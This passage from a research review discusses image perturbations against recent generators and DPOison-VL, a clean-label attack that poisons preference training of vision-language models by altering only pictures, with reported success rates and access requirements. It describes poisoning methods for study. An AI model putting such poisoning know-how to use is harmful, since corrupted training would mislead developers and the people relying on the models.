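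Perturbations made for newer models can do better. *VETO* (2026) describes protections optimised on FLUX.2, a recent generator, that kept working on modified versions of it, on a smaller model from the same family and after common image transformations. These protections prevent someone from editing a picture with AI and do not affect training. But they show that small perturbations can still disrupt a current generator when their maker has access to it.

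The evidence is more direct for vision-language models. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They altered only the pictures, left every prompt and answer correct, and tested the attack on open models including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, both from 2025. With 2% of the data poisoned, up to 98% of attacks succeeded. The method aligns training gradients instead of matching features, and it requires the weights of the whole initial model, whereas Shadowcast needs only the vision encoder. So correctly captioned pictures can still poison recent models, but it remains untested whether a collision in the encoder alone would be enough.
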